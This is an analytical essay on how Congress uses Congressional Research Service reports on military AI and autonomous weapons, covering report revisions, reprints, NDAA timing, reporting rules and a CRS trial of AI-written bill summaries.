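Comparing versions is easier on EveryCRSReport. Duke Law (2019) described its "Revision History" sidebar, which marks the changes between versions and estimates how much of the text is new. In one CRS text on presidential vetoes, the latest revision had changed 27 percent of the content. A reader who compared the May 2023 and March 2026 editions of IF11150 this way would see that CRS had changed its statement about whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons.

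Saved copies go out of date quickly. Sayler revised the primer on March 26, 2026, 11 days after Longterm Wiki saved the page, and EveryCRSReport has that later edition. It is best to check the date on congress.gov first, then use the archive to see what has changed.

### Reprints and a misleading headline

Many people read CRS reports on other websites. Works of the US government have no copyright in the United States, so anyone may reprint the reports, although some may include images or other material that belongs to someone else. Aftergood told *The Washington Times* in 2018 that left-wing, right-wing and mainstream publications all quoted CRS reports. That March, *The New York Times* used a CRS report on military pay to correct President Trump's claim about the size of a raise (Federation of American Scientists, 2018).

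The reports on AI and defense also circulate as reprints, which do not change when CRS revises the original. USNI News (2021), the news service of the US Naval Institute, reprinted the opening of the November 17, 2021, edition of IF11150. The first line gives that date, but the page still contains the claim that the United States "does not currently have LAWS in its inventory," which CRS no longer makes.

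At least two outside websites have copies of the In Focus on the UN talks. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, hosts the August 2019 original by Liu and Moodie. That copy's header has the address of CRS's internal website, so it seems to be the edition for Congress. The news site Eurasia Review reprinted Sayler's later version and labeled it "Analysis." CRS had changed both the text and the author between the two versions, but a reader who found only one copy would not know that.

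A more serious mistake is to treat a CRS report as the view of Congress. In early 2026 the trade site Army Recognition covered Sayler's updated primer on emerging technologies and said in its headline that Congress was signaling where America's next wars would be decided. The site credited CRS and explained that such primers are meant to inform lawmakers, but it also wrote that the primer showed what Congress was "preparing to oversee and fund."

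In the primer's November 2022 edition, Sayler attributed its list of six technologies to the National Defense Strategy, a Pentagon document, and to senior defense and intelligence officials. Congress did not choose the technologies. The list had also not changed in more than three years, so its appearance in January 2026 was not evidence of a new priority.

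## How does Congress use the reports in debates on AI and defense?

Congress uses CRS heavily, but most of that use is not publicly recorded. A staffer who reads Sayler's primer on autonomous weapons before a hearing, or phones her about it, has used her work. If a committee report or a member's letter then names the primer, that is a citation. Showing influence requires more evidence, that Congress wrote or changed a provision because of what CRS told it. Evidence of use is easy to find, but public citations of the AI and defense reports are scarce, and the evidence of influence is circumstantial.

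### What the workload figures measure

In fiscal year 2024, CRS sent congressional offices about 75,000 custom responses, about 140 per member. First Branch Forecast, drawing on the agency's annual report, also listed about 1,000 new reports, 1,700 updates, 6,500 bill summaries, 2,500 confidential memoranda and 1,850 in-person consultations. The figures have been steady for a decade.

CRS counts a response the same way whether a senator based an amendment on it or a staffer never opened it, so it is hard to tell from the counts how Congress used the responses. Many requests have nothing to do with legislation. CRS Director Karen Donfried told a House hearing in June 2026 that her agency does "a lot with your constituent requests," such as finding out what grants are available, according to excerpts published by the Committee on House Administration.

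Hardly anyone has studied how staffers use what CRS sends them. The newsletter First Branch Forecast notes that Congress discourages its staff from answering surveys, and few researchers have observed congressional offices in person. The newsletter describes staffers as short of time and unlikely to search CRS's website. A three-page In Focus suits them better than a 40-page report, which may be one reason short texts have become predominant in the AI and defense series.

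Some members have said that CRS helps them. Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, said at a March 2024 hearing that his team regularly used CRS and that its amendments, bills and letters were "better because of CRS' involvement." The Republican chair, Stephanie Bice, called the analysts' work "invaluable." Both remarks are in the Committee on House Administration's transcript, *Legislative Proposals to Support Modernizing the Congressional Research Services* (2024). Kilmer was speaking in front of CRS's interim director, and he did not name an amendment that CRS had improved. Still, he was claiming that CRS influenced his team's work, and a count of memoranda cannot measure that influence.

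### CRS in the NDAA year

Congress passes much of its legislation on military AI through the NDAA, so that bill's calendar largely determines when a CRS paper is useful. The House and Senate armed services committees each write a version and vote on it in a session called a markup, usually in late spring or early summer, and background papers help most before then. In 2026 CRS revised its primer on LAWS on March 26, about ten weeks before the House markup. Its paper on AI and the size of the armed forces is dated June 4, the day of that markup, which was too late for the committee's draft, but members could still use it for floor amendments.

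The questions at the end of each primer are well suited to hearings, where a member has only a few minutes with each witness. Members don't have to credit CRS for a question, so a transcript would rarely show that a question came from Sayler's list.

CRS's Insight *FY2027 NDAA* (IN12704, 2026) tracks the current bills through Congress up to July 24. The House committee approved its version 44–12, and the Senate committee approved its own 18–9. On June 30 the House rejected the first proposed terms for debate, but it passed the bill, H.R. 8800, by 216–212 on July 22. In the Senate, a motion to limit debate on taking up the committee's bill, S. 4784, failed on July 14 with 50 of the 60 votes it needed.

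IN12704 does not compare what the two bills would do about AI. A staffer who wanted that comparison could ask CRS for a memorandum or turn to outside work, such as *The NDAA*, a July commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). According to the commentary, the House committee's text would give DOD a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, with procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for the use of force. The Senate committee's text would put a much more detailed policy into law. It keeps the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard from Directive 3000.09 but does not address the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether DOD could keep granting them.

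After a bill becomes law, CRS summarizes it, which saves staffers a long search through the statute. CRS's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), IF13197, came out on April 7, almost four months after the president signed the act. It covers a ban on DOD's use of AI from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies (section 1532), a team to set standards for assessing AI models (section 1533), and a steering committee on advanced AI (section 1535), along with provisions for the State Department and the intelligence agencies.

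The summary is less helpful for oversight, however, because it gives no deadlines for the AI provisions and leaves out section 1061, which requires DOD to report waivers of its autonomous weapons rules. Some of the deadlines have already passed. DOD had until April 1 to set up the steering committee, whose report is due on January 31, 2027. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public material showing that the committee existed. They also noted that DOD has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, and that the definition of "major" excludes any system with fewer than 500 users a year. That could exclude some of the most powerful systems.

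Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing on plans for the steering committee, weeks before CRS published IF13197.

Congress had still not finished the fiscal 2027 NDAA on December 3, 2026. That day, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward a bill that could combine the NDAA, a farm bill and temporary government funding, Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. Thune said negotiators might release the text that weekend. The funding deadline was December 11. According to CRS, Congress has enacted the defense bill an average of 45 days into the fiscal year since fiscal 1977. December 3 was 63 days into fiscal 2027.

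### The Autonomous Warfare Command

CRS can enter a debate late, as one provision still under negotiation shows. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a new combatant command, a top-level headquarters that directs forces from several services, for robotic and autonomous weapons. A four-star general would lead it, according to Novelly's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). Committee chairman Roger Wicker said it would help the military "embrace 21st century warfare." Critics quoted on Common Dreams expected redundancy and waste. The provision, section 917, would allow but not require DOD to create the command.

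Hegseth then announced a command of his own, the Autonomous Warfare Command, in a speech on September 30. He presented it as the military's twelfth combatant command, Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. CRS published an Insight on the command, IN12757 by Gettinger and Sayler, seven weeks later. Targeted News Service listed it on November 19 under the title *Autonomous Warfare Command: Background and Considerations for Congress*.

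The senators had therefore made their proposal five months before CRS published the Insight. The Insight could still help Congress decide whether to keep section 917, change it or drop it now that Hegseth was going ahead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that congressional officials told reporters in June that Ukraine's example had partly inspired the proposal. Similar statements about CRS would make its influence much easier to judge.

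### Few public citations

Web searches found no speech, letter, committee report or hearing document in which a member of either party or a committee cites one of the AI and defense reports. The closest example is a December 17, 2025, post by the Senate Republican Leader (2025), which cites a CRS primer on the NDAA process to show that Congress had passed the act 64 years in a row. The post credits the primer to "U.S. Congress," so a search for CRS by name would miss it.

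Some citations of the AI reports probably exist. A full-text search of the *Congressional Record* and the committee reports on the fiscal 2027 bills, H.Rept. 119-698 and S.Rept. 119-127, would be a better test than a web search. But there are good reasons to expect only a few. The Senate Armed Services Committee held its full markup and six of its seven subcommittee markups in closed session in June, so outsiders could not hear which sources members relied on. The final negotiations are private too. Heitshusen and Gettinger recorded that the chambers set up no conference committee for the fiscal 2026 act, and that leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final text among themselves. Members can also use CRS's private answers to their questions without mentioning the agency. Donfried assured them in June that "No one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS."

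People outside Congress cite the reports more openly. Basumallik and colleagues quoted Sayler on what the directive means by "human judgment" and then suggested changes to the law. Advocates and lawyers can thus bring her explanations to lawmakers, even if no one in Congress has read the primer.

### Did CRS influence the reporting rules?

Three NDAAs in a row have required DOD to tell Congress more about how it applies Directive 3000.09. Sayler had raised a related question before the first of them, which makes this sequence a reasonable test of influence:

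| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | DOD revises the directive |
| May 2023 | Sayler's primer asks whether weapons reviews would be sufficient if the US chose to develop LAWS |
| December 2023 | Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act: DOD must brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive |
| December 2024 | Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act: DOD must report each year through 2029 on the LAWS it approves and deploys, including any that received waivers |
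| January 2025 | CRS updates the primer and repeats the question |
| December 2025 | Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act: DOD must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver, with the reason, the system and the expected duration |
| March 2026 | Sayler's Insight on Anthropic lists further notifications, and writing the directive into law, as options |
| June 2026 | The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill would write a detailed policy on autonomous weapons into law |

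The timing is consistent with CRS having prompted Congress, but the content matches only loosely. Sayler asked whether the reviews were good enough, and Congress required DOD to report on them. That requirement could begin to answer her question, but it is also an ordinary response to any policy lawmakers want to watch. A staffer could also have found the waiver clause in the directive itself, which is public.

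There are other explanations for each step. DOD's revision in January 2023 gave Congress an obvious reason to ask for notice of the next one. Basumallik and colleagues saw lawmakers then building on their own earlier requirements as the subject became more prominent. Annual reports can reach Congress many months after a waiver, for example, so a 30-day notice was a natural addition. In one case, a new law may well have prompted CRS to update its primer, since the January 2, 2025 edition came out ten days after the president signed the fiscal 2025 act.

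The best match in the table is the most recent. In its March 2026 Insight, CRS offered Congress the option of writing the directive's requirements into law, and three months later a Senate committee voted to do something similar. But the dispute between DOD and Anthropic had put autonomous weapons in the news that spring, and it could have prompted both the Insight and the bill. A presidential memorandum of June 5 ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, and it may also have affected the Senate version, which the committee finished on June 10. The memorandum can hardly explain the House text, because the House committee had taken up its bill on June 4.

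CRS could still have played a larger role. Sayler may have helped a committee draft section 1061 in a confidential memorandum, and the published reports would then not show her full part. Firmer evidence would have to come from inside Congress, such as a staffer's account of where the wording came from or a released memorandum that proposes the wording and predates the bill.

### Speed, and the trial of AI summaries

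The House can also take up NDAA amendments too quickly for CRS to write a paper on each one. On July 21 it agreed to allow 320 amendments to H.R. 8800, and it passed the bill the next day. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that when a deadline is too short for a fully cited memorandum, CRS may call the staffer, ask what the member most urgently needs to know, and answer that.

She was testifying on June 25, 2026, at a hearing about whether AI could help. CRS has a backlog of bill summaries, mostly for bills that never reach the floor. Over two years, it tested six language models by having them summarize about 1,000 bills. Less than 3 percent of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

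Published accounts of the hearing do not name the six models or give more exact dates for the trial. If it ran until shortly before the hearing, the first tests were around mid-2024, with models far weaker than those now available. The result is therefore a poor guide to what CRS could do with a current model. The result also depends on what counted as a pass. A summary with one wrong clause would presumably fail, but correcting it might take an analyst less time than writing a new one. The accounts give no comparable figure for analysts' own first drafts.

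CRS has divided summarizing a bill into steps, and Donfried still thought an AI tool could handle an early one by picking out the bills headed to the floor, so that analysts could summarize those first. She asked for $1.6 million a year for five data scientists and AI developers and for a more specialized model that could handle confidential information. CRS and the Library's technology office plan to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027.

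Congressional offices began using AI before CRS had finished testing it. An amendment summary from the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, went to the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. Luna said afterward, the day before the hearing, that "most staff" use AI. Donfried advised members to come to CRS first because she was not confident that AI models could produce accurate analysis.

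Before the hearing, the newsletter First Branch Forecast argued that the committee should start with whether CRS's products meet staffers' needs, which it considered more important than how fast the agency can produce them. It suggested studying how staff in different jobs look for information, and pointed to a 2017 study in the British Parliament that surveyed 157 people about their use of research. It thought a dataset or dashboard might serve some staffers better than a report. The newsletter's publisher, the American Governance Institute, made a similar case in a letter to the committee, summarized in its *Reimagining CRS In the AI Era* (2026). A study of staff who work on the NDAA could ask whether they would prefer another primer or a side-by-side comparison of the House and Senate provisions on AI.
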